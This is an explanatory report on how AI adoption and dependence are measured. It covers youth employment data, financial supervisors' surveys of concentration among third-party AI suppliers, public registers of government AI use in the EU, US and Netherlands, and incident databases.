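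The larger American Community Survey is more precise but slower, with data only through 2024. From 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of about 2 points between the most and least exposed young workers, which could be due to chance. The ADP sample shows a gap of 13 points. The two sources agree in professional services, information and finance, at 21 and 23 points. In education, health and public administration, the American Community Survey shows exposed young workers doing better than others. Changes to the survey's weights explain some of the difference between the sources, but the national gap may still be much smaller than 19%.

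ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. Some young people may have found similar jobs at small new companies that the sample misses. Outsiders also cannot obtain the underlying data, and ADP, which helps fund the Stanford laboratory, may review papers to protect confidential information. Still, no official source is both as fast and as detailed as these records. The laboratory publishes the main results and, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), will update them every month.

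### What firms could do and what they did

The exposure scores in all these studies don't measure whether a firm uses AI, and a larger sample would not fix that. A programmer has the same score at a firm that bans AI as at one that gives every employee an agent, and had the same score in 2021, when neither firm could have bought an agent. Frank and colleagues average the scores by broad occupational group, which gives 0.07 for construction and 0.74 for computing and mathematics. These averages describe the share of tasks that language models could affect, but they also separate outdoor work from office work. This makes the effects of AI hard to distinguish from those of interest rates, remote work and education.

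ADP removes firms' identities from the data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check which firms had adopted AI. They tried two substitutes from the Anthropic Economic Index, one of which was Claude use by state. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use Claude least. But those states may differ in other ways, including how many people work remotely.

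The other substitute is more persuasive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by whether people mostly hand the work over to Claude or mostly do it with Claude's help. In occupations one standard deviation higher on handing work over, employment grew about 10 points less at ages 22–25 and about 4 points less at 26–30, with little difference at older ages. Doing the work with Claude's help predicted no significant fall in employment among the young. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern. The evidence still concerns occupations, though, not individual firms.

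Studies of actual AI adoption have found mixed results. Frank and colleagues cite a study which found that junior employment fell from 2023 at firms advertising for generative AI specialists, relative to other firms. They also cite Danish research that found no measurable effect on earnings, even where nearly everyone used chatbots. Firms that already plan to cut junior staff may be more likely to adopt AI, so a fall in junior employment at adopting firms may not be caused by AI. Even so, linking firms' answers in official AI surveys to their employment records would be a better test than another set of exposure scores.

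### Layoff notices and call centres

New York State asks employers, in the notice they must file before a mass layoff, whether AI or other automation contributed. A yes would link job losses at a named firm to AI, which the ADP records cannot do.

But the notice covers layoffs, and the decline in the ADP records comes from reduced hiring. A bank that used AI to avoid recruiting fifty graduates would have nothing to file. The Stanford finding could therefore be correct even if no employer ever ticked the box. Employers' answers may also overstate or understate AI's role. Frank and colleagues describe "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for cuts they made for financial reasons, while other employers may prefer not to tell the state that they replaced people with software.

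Call centres could offer a different test, because chatbots are especially good at answering routine questions. Suppose in the years after chatbots became common, call centre employment fell by 5% worldwide, starting in rich countries, while the industry in one lower-wage country reported that it was still adding workers.

Both figures could be right. The figure for the growing industry might include other office work, and companies might be moving calls there from places where wages are higher. Such moves alone would leave the world total unchanged, so they could not explain the global fall. Chatbots could explain it, but so could better self-service websites or customers calling less. Records of how many enquiries each company received and how many a person answered would help to separate these causes. Call-centre companies may well keep such records, but neither employment figure would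 include them.

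## Monitoring AI dependence in the financial system

Economists and statistical agencies built most of the systems described so far to study the economy. Financial supervisors, by contrast, ask banks and insurers about AI because they fear that a fault at one supplier could disrupt many institutions at once.

Financial supervisors have an advantage in monitoring AI dependence because they know which institutions they oversee and can require them to answer questions. If a bank reports a fragile system, its supervisor can follow up, whereas the Census Bureau may use a firm's answers only for statistics. Supervisors also have a theory of how a shared weakness spreads. If forty banks rely on one AI model to check payments for fraud and the model fails, each bank must either hold payments back or send them unchecked. If the banks hold them back, customers waiting for that money may miss payments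 of their own, which can spread the disruption to banks that never used the model.

A shared model can also do damage even when it works as designed. If many funds use it to interpret the same news, they may all sell the same shares, and the falling price may lead the model to recommend selling more.

### What supervisors collect

The broadest account of this work is the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, most often by surveying financial institutions, and participation was usually voluntary. Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year,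 and none did so more often.

The table shows what the members collected on each subject and which indicators the Financial Stability Board suggests. A direct indicator measures the subject itself, while a proxy gives only indirect evidence of it.

| Subject | What authorities collect now | Suggested indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Surveys, public data, some supervisory reports | Direct: inventories of AI uses by activity, type and importance; share of institutions using AI. Proxy: patents, AI-related jobs, technology spending |
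| Third-party dependence | Often whether AI comes from outside; rarely how critical it is | Share of AI applications from third parties; number of critical services per supplier; incidents at suppliers |
| Correlated markets | Very little | Proxies only: number of institutions using each model; statistical links between AI use and price movements; autonomy of trading models |
| Cyber risk | General reports of cyber incidents | AI-related attacks on the sector; incidents inside institutions; incidents at AI suppliers |
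| Model risk and governance | Survey questions and discussions with firms | AI's share of all models in use; faults found by supervisors; degree of automated decision-making |
| Fraud and disinformation | – | Fraud cases involving generative AI; false AI-generated news; customer complaints |

The proxies are easy to collect but can mislead about whether dependence is rising. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, but AI's share of their applications levelled off in the last three, just as generative AI arrived. It is more likely that the banks had begun to buy AI from other companies than that they were losing interest in it. Buying AI produces no patents for the buyer and makes it more dependent on the seller.

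Correlated markets are the hardest subject to measure. No direct indicator exists yet, because it would have to capture how different institutions' models react to one another, perhaps in a simulated crisis. There is also little evidence so far that AI has made markets move together. One promising method is to study outages, which cut off all of an AI system's users at once and so can reveal a dependence that no investor has reported. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices.

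Members also acknowledged that they use different definitions of AI and that firms classify the same product differently. For example, some banks call a model they have bought and adapted "third-party", while others call it "internally developed". Many authorities learn of failures through general incident reports, which may not make clear that AI was involved. The Financial Stability Board could not yet identify specific indicators for misaligned AI systems, whose aims or outputs depart from what their developers or users intended.

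### The supply chain behind a bank's chatbot

Few financial institutions could afford to train a leading generative model themselves, so they often have to use another company's model or none at all. The Financial Stability Board therefore chose generative AI for its case study of third-party dependence. It divided the supply chain into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and applications.

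A bank whose customers ask a chatbot about their mortgages might buy the application from a software company. The application sends each question to a model that another company trained, partly on data from specialist suppliers. The model runs in a cloud company's data centre, on chips from one of very few manufacturers.

Chips are the most concentrated layer, but losing a chip maker would probably affect the bank slowly, because servers already in place would keep running. A cloud failure could take the chatbot offline within minutes. A faulty model update might do more harm than either, because the chatbot would keep answering and weeks might pass before anyone noticed that its answers were wrong. Supervisors therefore need to know both how few suppliers each layer has and how quickly a failure there would reach customers.

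Some companies sell cloud computing and AI models as a package. This is often convenient and fast, but it makes the provider harder to leave. It can also undermine attempts to spread risk, because a bank that pays for two models gains little protection from an outage if both run in the same cloud.

Open-weight models make banks less dependent on developers, because a bank can store such a model on its own machines and keep using it whatever happens to the developer. But forty banks that each run a copy of the same model would still share its errors. These models also often come without a formal contract, so a supervisor who asked only for lists of contracts would miss them.

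### Criticality, concentration and substitutability

The Financial Stability Board applies three main tests to judge when dependence on a supplier is dangerous: whether the service is essential to institutions, whether many of them get it from the same supplier, and whether it is hard to replace. The concern is greatest when a service meets all three.

A service is critical if its failure could significantly impair an institution's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. The same product can be critical at one bank and trivial at another, and its status can change as staff come to rely on it. Authorities that measure criticality mostly accept the institutions' own ratings. Supervisors may find better evidence by searching for AI suppliers in the recovery plans that banks prepare for a crisis and, in some countries, in banks' maps of the outside services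 on which their critical operations depend.

How concentrated AI use appears depends on which layer of suppliers a supervisor counts. Suppose forty banks buy software that screens loan applications from twenty vendors, each with two bank customers. Each vendor serves 5% of the banks and any three serve 15%, so a supervisor who counts direct contracts finds no concentration. The chance that two banks picked at random share a vendor is 1 in 39, or less than 3%.

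Now suppose nineteen of the vendors built their software on the same language model. Counting banks by model rather than by vendor would show that 38 of the 40, or 95%, depend on that model. The chance that two banks picked at random share a model is (38 × 37 + 2 × 1) / (40 × 39), or about 90%. If an update made the model reject too many applicants from one region, nearly every bank would start refusing the same people, who would have few other banks to turn to.

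Weighting banks by assets can change this picture. If the two banks with the other model hold 40% of the sector's assets, the banks using the common model hold 60%. The Financial Stability Board also suggests measuring the share of assets held by institutions whose critical operations rely on third-party AI. The 95% figure is a better guide to how many banks need a warning, and the 60% figure is a better guide to how badly lending could suffer.

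To make the second count, the supervisor needs to know which model each product uses. It could ask the forty banks, which would have to ask their vendors. Asking the twenty vendors directly would be quicker, but they may be outside its authority, and existing surveys generally do not include them. Vendors can also change models between surveys, so the supervisor would need to learn of those changes. The Financial Stability Board calls a supplier's own suppliers "nth parties" and considers them among the hardest parts of the chain to assess.

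Substitutability has received the least attention. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that any authority was evaluating it in depth. It suggests comparing the cost and performance of competing models, counting the competitors, and estimating how much money and time a switch would take. Public rankings make models easy to compare but can mislead, because a rival that scores just as well may still be no substitute in an emergency. A bank might need three weeks to test the rival on its own loan applications but be able to manage without the software for only two days. If 38 banks tried to switch on the same afternoon, the rival's supplier might not have enough computing capacity for them all.

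### The British survey

The best public data on these questions come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% used AI, and third parties had supplied a third of the uses they reported. The firms rated 16% of uses as highly material, meaning important for their business or finances. Nearly half (46%) said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had made it.

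The survey also asked each firm to name its top three suppliers of cloud computing, models and data. The three most-named companies accounted for 73% of the answers for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. The share for models was 18% in 2022.

These percentages are shares of answers, not of firms, so they can understate how many firms use a given supplier. If every firm names three model suppliers, a supplier that all of them use still gets only a third of the answers. A supplier also counts the same whether a firm uses it for one minor tool or for its most important system.

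The 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* came out on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) report its main results.

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196, of which 105 completed the full survey |
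| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material systems, as a share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |
| Third-party share of highly material systems | 35% | 53% |

Firms reported more highly material systems in 2026 than in 2024. These systems fell from 16% to 7% of the total only because the total more than doubled. The third-party share of highly material systems also rose from 35% to 53%, so the number supplied by third parties must have grown by at least half. Some of that growth may reflect the larger number of respondents, and the regulators warn against direct comparisons. The ten firms with the most AI systems reported 43% of the total, so a change in how one of them classifies its software could move the national percentages.

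Another DIGIT figure suggests that third-party dependence is much higher than 39%. Generative AI made up 56% of all reported systems, so even if every third-party system was generative, another 17% of systems were generative but counted as the firms' own. Since hardly any financial firm trains such a model from scratch, most of these systems probably rely on another company's model. The survey's main measure of dependence therefore has the same weakness as the vendor count in the loan example.

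Firms know much less about third-party AI than about their own. In the 2026 British survey, 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of their internal systems, while 24% reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Firms seem aware of the problem. Wraight reports that 40% rated critical third-party dependence a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within three years. But a firm that doesn't know which model its supplier uses cannot report it to a regulator.

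The survey is more useful for following a new capability. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to have agents making trades, starting payments or approving decisions about customers within a year. A supervisor could contact those few firms before the practice spread. But the last three editions were two years apart, so the practice may spread before the next one. The results are published fairly quickly once the survey closes. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Whittaker, 2026) gives 31 July as the closing date, less than three months before publication.

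### Why a survey of all businesses can give a much lower rate

The British government also surveys AI adoption across the whole economy. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), the second in the series, covers how far businesses have adopted AI, what hinders them and what effects they report. If a survey of this kind found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate used AI, that would not contradict the 86% in the regulators' survey.

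Most of the gap could come from the mix of firms. In a hypothetical category of 1,000 firms, 50 might be banks and insurers like those that answer the regulators, and 950 might be small mortgage brokers, financial advisers and estate agents. If 86% of the first group and 18% of the second use AI, that makes 43 plus 171 firms, or 21% of the category. The banks and insurers raise the rate by only about three percentage points, although they hold most of the money.

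Different definitions of AI may add to the gap. The regulators count older forms of machine learning. In 2024 the most common type of model was gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision rules into one prediction and is not the technology behind chatbots. An estate agent whose software values houses in a similar way might not think of it as AI. Firms that use AI may also be more likely to answer a voluntary survey about it, which would raise the regulators' figure.

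The 21% figure would be nearly useless to a supervisor worried about the failure of a shared model, because it would give a two-person brokerage the same weight as a national bank. It would be more relevant to a consumer regulator worried about small advisers who paste clients' details into a chatbot. Neither rate would show whether the users depend on the same supplier.

### Supervising the suppliers

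Britain has begun to supervise some suppliers directly. Under rules in force since January 2025, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if the financial system depends on its services. It has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Wraight, the regulators were due to begin overseeing them on 13 July 2026. Banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and for planning how to cope if one fails.

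The choice of companies fits the evidence on cloud computing, where the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported in 2026. It fits the model layer less well, because the list includes Google and Microsoft, which also develop models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. HM Treasury's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published on 14 July, is mainly about helping the sector adopt AI faster. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), the plan also recommends speeding up the scheme and assessing key AI and cloud providers.

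This kind of supervision focuses on resilience, which mainly means keeping services running and restoring them after a failure. It works well for cloud computing because outages are obvious. But a model that runs without interruption could pass every resilience test and still misjudge certain borrowers. To find that fault, supervisors would have to compare the decisions of several banks that use the model.

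### What health and energy would need

To copy this approach, a health regulator would first have to decide which hospital activities are critical, as bank supervisors have done for payments and other essential services. Emergency triage would surely qualify, unlike drafting recruitment advertisements. The regulator would then need a register listing the AI product used for each critical activity, the model behind it and the company that runs the model, as well as a legal right to obtain this information. With this register, the regulator could have seen that the fifty hospital groups in the earlier example shared a triage model, and when one group reported a missed emergency, it could have checked the other forty-nine.

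The regulator might be able to start by questioning a few suppliers of hospital records systems rather than thousands of hospitals, because many US hospitals get generative AI from the supplier of their records system. Tools that hospitals bought elsewhere or built themselves would take longer to trace.

Location matters more to substitutability in health care than in finance. If a hospital's triage tool fails, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital, unless that hospital relies on the same model. National concentration could be low even if every hospital in one city shared a supplier, so the register would need to record hospitals' locations. Hospitals could also measure their dependence by working without the tool for a few hours at a quiet time and recording how much longer patients waited.

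In energy, correlated errors may be the greater danger. Suppose most electricity companies in a region forecast demand with software built on the same model, and the model underestimates how much heating people will use on an unusually cold evening. The companies would all arrange too little power at once and would struggle to buy the rest from one another. An electricity company can compare its forecast with actual demand the next day, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake. An energy regulator could collect these forecast errors and check whether companies with the same model tend to be wrong at the same time. It would have to keep the results secure, because an attacker could use a list of companies with a common weakness.

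## Public registers of AI systems in use

A public register of AI systems lists individual deployments. Each entry names an organisation, describes a system it uses and states what the system is for. Readers can use a register to find a specific risky system, if someone has entered it, whereas a survey gives them only a rate for a whole group.

Most registers cover only governments' own use of AI, and few governments have one. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Three of them had a mandatory register of those uses, and ten had a voluntary one.

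An analyst could test how useful a register is for monitoring by trying to find out from it how many public bodies use the same model for decisions about people, and whether that number has doubled in the past six months. The answers would show shared dependence on a model and how quickly it is spreading.

### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes special duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. Under Article 49, the provider of such a system, usually the application developer, must enter it in an EU database before putting it on the market. A public authority must then register its own use of the system, and may not use one that the provider has not registered. Private users have no such duty, so a private hospital, unlike a public one, would not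 have to register its use of a triage tool.

| Type of system | Who registers | Where the entry goes |
|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as hiring, benefits and triage | Provider, and any public authority that uses it | Public database |
| An Annex III use that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Provider | Public database |
| Biometrics, policing, migration and border control, when authorities in those fields use them | Provider and public authority | Closed section, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read |
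| Critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply | National rules decide | National register |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts | Nobody, unless Annex III also covers the use | – |

A provider's entry gives the system's trade name, its purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available and whether it is still on the market. A public authority's entry links to the provider's entry and summarises the authority's assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and privacy. Entries in the closed section concern some of the decisions that can harm people most, but they are shorter and omit the description of data and logic.

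The link between the two entries is the most useful feature for monitoring. An analyst could count the links to find out how many public bodies use the same product. If the provider of a triage tool reported a serious incident, as the Act separately requires, the authorities could warn every public hospital that uses the tool. But the Act does not require the entries to list which model a product contains, so a model shared by several products would go unnoticed, as with the banks' loan software.

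The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended these rules in July 2026. The European Commission had wanted to end registration for Annex III systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk, but the duty remains, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Under the Omnibus, however, these entries omit the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The public can still see which exemption a provider claims. A national authority can ask for the full assessment, though it would first need some reason to be suspicious.

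The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission had proposed to tie their start to the readiness of supporting measures, but the final text sets fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) explains. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers the rules that define high-risk systems and the duties of providers and users, but does not mention Article 49. Since providers can hardly register a high-risk system before the definition applies, registration will probably start in practice in December 2027.

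Even then, many older systems will be missing. A system already on the market by that date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the number of entries doubled that summer, the cause might be a rush to meet the deadline, with no change in use. For now, the analyst cannot answer either question from the database. From 2028, it should allow a partial answer to the first, for shared products but not for shared models.

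### The US federal inventories

A 2020 executive order told US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act later made the list a legal duty. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the questions each year and combines the answers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic and applied research.

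The latest US federal AI inventory, for 2025, has 3,611 entries. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the inventories for 2023, which had 710 entries, and 2024, which had 2,133. On those figures, the total grew by 69% from 2024 to 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the growth at 105% because it used a 2024 total of 1,757.

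Disclosed federal AI use grew by 70% in 2025, or by 51% without NASA, but neither percentage measures the growth of actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 when it started to include research and development projects. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a spokeswoman said the agency's actual use had not changed much. Many entries also describe systems that are not in regular use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of entries with a known stage were pilots or had not yet reached deployment.

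Agencies mark a use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. They marked 445 uses, or 12%, as high-impact. "Principal basis" leaves a lot of room for judgement. If a nurse accepts a triage tool's recommendation 95 times out of 100, one official might call the tool the principal basis for the decision, and another might say the nurse decides.

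Agencies must answer nine extra questions about each deployed use they label high-impact, on subjects such as testing, monitoring and appeals. If they remove the label, they no longer have to answer them. Das and colleagues traced 272 uses that agencies had marked in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, and found that 44 were not labelled high-impact in 2025. Agencies moved 28 of these into the ordinary category, which requires no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them. The other 16 went into a category for uses that an agency presumes to be high-impact but decides are not, which requires a written reason. The Justice Department had 32 uses in that category and gave the same sentence as its reason for each.

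The high-impact label can also differ between entries for the same tool. PATTERN, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs marked it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. An analyst who searched only high-impact entries for shared tools would have missed the Bureau's entry.

Auditors have found larger gaps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the tax authority, the IRS, had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025. Of these, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. The IRS's internal list was also incomplete. According to MeriTalk, GAO also found that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024.

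The most widely used tools are described in the least detail. An agency can report common uses of commercial AI, such as drafting documents or writing code, once for the whole organisation. In the 2025 file for these uses, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot. The file doesn't record how many employees use it, what data they use it with or who supervises its use. High-impact uses of the same products still require their own entries, but they get them only if someone in the agency recognises them as high-impact.

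### A search for one company's model

A political dispute in early 2026 tested the inventories in practice. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company and the Defense Department disagreed about how the military could use it. A court paused the order on 26 March, according to the government's purchasing agency, the GSA (2026). In the meantime, agencies and journalists needed to know where the government used Claude.

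On the day of the order, Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) used one of the inventories to identify a Claude pilot at the Office of Personnel Management. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* then reviewed the disclosures of 20 agencies and found Claude or Anthropic in roughly half. Some entries were precise. NASA gave the exact version of Claude behind two chatbots, and the Department of Veterans Affairs described the supply chain for a security product from Andesite AI, which reached Claude through Amazon's cloud.

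But FedScoop considers its count "almost certainly an undercount". About 100 Treasury engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding, but the Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude. The federal form has a field for the vendor but none for the model, so Claude appeared only where it was the named product or an official had chosen to mention it.

Most of the uses FedScoop found were for coding, drafting and summarising. To answer the first question, an analyst would have to search for the model's name and then pick out the entries that concern decisions about people. The resulting count would be a minimum, and the analyst could not estimate how many uses it missed.

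OMB publishes the combined inventory once a year, and agencies submitted the latest entries by December 2025. Entries for pilots and deployed systems have a field for the start date, so an analyst could reconstruct some of the growth up to that point, but not the growth in the second half of 2026. Agencies can also update their own lists between publications. FedScoop reported that the Office of Personnel Management removed Claude from its inventory after the order and added other uses with earlier dates. An analyst who had not saved the old version would therefore reconstruct a different history.

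Tracking a single system from year to year is also difficult. OMB asks agencies for a permanent identifier for each use but lets them delete it from the lists they publish, and 704 entries in the combined 2025 file have none. Das and colleagues had to match entries by title and description, and linked 1,332 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 to an entry in 2025. The other 801 uses may have ended, or agencies may have renamed, merged or split them. OMB should be able to match entries more reliably if it keeps the identifiers that agencies submit, though not every agency maintains them.

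### The Dutch algorithm register

The Netherlands has one of the largest national registers, with 1,507 records in mid-2026 by Das and Guha's count. The Dutch Algorithm Register covers algorithms whether or not they use AI. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first. This broad scope avoids arguments about what counts as AI and includes simple rules, which can harm people as badly as a language model can. The economic affairs ministry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025) explains that the register's guidance separates high-risk AI systems (category A) from other "impactful" algorithms (category B).

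The register is growing fast, but largely because public bodies are catching up on registration. It had 675 entries on 1 January 2025, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, and 1,424 by spring 2026. During that period, after members of parliament complained about slow progress, the ministries promised to register all their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. However, one ministry's timetable, sent to the Tweede Kamer (2025), left most of its impactful algorithms until the end of 2026, so the register is still incomplete by the government's own plans.

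Comparison with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European catalogue of AI in public services, suggests that the Dutch register may be missing many systems. Das and Guha could match only nine of the catalogue's 168 Dutch records, about 5%, to entries in the register. This percentage does not measure the register's coverage, because the catalogue includes many pilots, while 91% of the register's entries with a known stage are in operation, and the same system may have different names in the two lists. Still, with so little overlap, a system's absence from the register is weak evidence that nobody uses it.

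Public bodies also have a reason to understate risk. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) found in 2024 that government organisations rated 30 of their AI systems as high-risk. It warned that they had an incentive to choose a lower rating to avoid the AI Act's strict requirements. The US reclassifications are consistent with the same incentive.

An analyst could search the Dutch descriptions for a product's name and get a rough count of the bodies that use it, but could find a shared model only where the entries mention it. The entry summaries are a poor guide to how fast a system spreads, because they show the date of the last change, which may be long after the system came into use. Where an entry also gives a start date, the analyst could sort by that, but counts for the latest months would always be too low until late registrations arrived. The doubling in 2025 and early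 2026 would have been wrongly read as a surge in use.

### Paperwork and practical use

Critics object that registers become a formality, with officials filling in forms that nobody reads. The evidence on compliance supports their concern. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 US inventory lacked some of the required risk information. Answers can also get worse from one year to the next. In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs described in detail the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and social circumstances. In 2025 it left the question blank, and nothing suggests that the system had changed.

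A legal or political mandate helps fill a register, but slowly. Britain made its register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, mandatory for central government in 2024. Data in government (2025), an official blog, reported 59 records in May 2025, of which 53 had arrived in the previous twelve months. Das and Guha counted 133 a year later. An official who oversaw the work told the Open Government Partnership that teams did not necessarily submit their records immediately after agreeing to in a meeting, so staff had to follow up with them.

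Deadlines with consequences seem to work better, though they can also prompt convenient reclassifications. US agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum safety practices to high-impact AI uses or end them. According to Das and colleagues, the Department of Veterans Affairs afterwards completed its missing answers for most uses and moved the rest into categories that did not require any.

Incomplete registers have been useful because they gave outsiders specific statements to test. Journalists used them to trace Claude within hours, when formal requests to each agency would have taken weeks. Auditors checked the IRS inventory and found uses that were missing from it. Researchers noticed that the Justice Department had repeated one sentence 32 times. There is much less evidence that a regulator has used a register to find and stop a dangerous system. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland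 Security retired Hurricane Score, a risk score used in case management, but Das and colleagues do not link the decision to the system's appearance in the inventory.

Longer forms may not fix the gaps in registers. Das and Guha compared registers on 23 kinds of information. The US inventory covers 21 of them, and agencies complete about 55% of the fields on average. Argentina's register covers five, and all are complete. Adding a field for the underlying model would make the US inventory far more useful for tracing shared faults, but many agencies would have to get that information from their suppliers, and they already leave blank some fields they could fill in themselves.

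## Incident counts and the missing measure of exposure

Public registers list AI systems that may never have hurt anyone. Incident databases start from a harm and work back to the system involved. One of the best known, the AI Incident Database, recorded 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. That is a rise of 55%, but it does not show that AI became more dangerous, because a count mixes the three factors described in the first section:

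recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

If the use of AI doubled that year and the database recorded the same share of harms as before, harm per use fell by 22% (1.55 / 2 = 0.78). ChatGPT grew from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million in December, but the database also covers driverless cars, facial recognition and deepfakes, and their use grew at other rates.

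In 2026, a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode as a sign of strong public demand for such judgements and of the care needed in making them.

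### How the two main databases collect cases

Volunteers submit news articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs to an existing record. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Near misses count too, but generally only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, an event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

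By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, mostly by sending in stories they happened to read. The annual count therefore depends partly on the reading habits and spare time of a small group of people.

The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, relies much more on software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and passes on the groups that concern AI. Language models then sort the events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

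The OECD's larger total does not mean the OECD finds six times as many real events. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate events. A death in March, a lawsuit in June and a settlement the next year could be counted as three incidents, whereas the volunteers' database would normally keep them in one record.

The OECD also replaced its older machine-learning software with language models in November 2024. Schwab and colleagues report a sharper increase in the monitor's figures from January 2025, and part of that increase may come from the new method. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share accounts for the growing attention to AI, but it does not measure safety either, since it would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI investment.

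Both databases miss any harm that does not become news. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and tell someone, and then the database must pick up the report and accept it as an incident. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user can go through all these steps within a day, but if a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, nobody may ever recognise that AI played a part.

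Incident databases are especially likely to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. Specialised collections can also be skewed. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers failures of AI agents, one research website supplied more records than any other source, and companies that conscientiously disclose their faults look worse than those that don't.

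Incidents also vary in size. The agent registry gives a coordinated attack one record, no matter how many victims it had. If the faulty triage model in the earlier example missed 500 emergencies across 50 hospital groups, a database might list one incident, several or none.

### Comparing news reports with mandatory reports

In California, a news-based database can be checked against fuller records, which is rarely possible elsewhere. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's records of autonomous vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025. The state received up to 22 collision reports a month, while the database recorded at most four incidents in any month.

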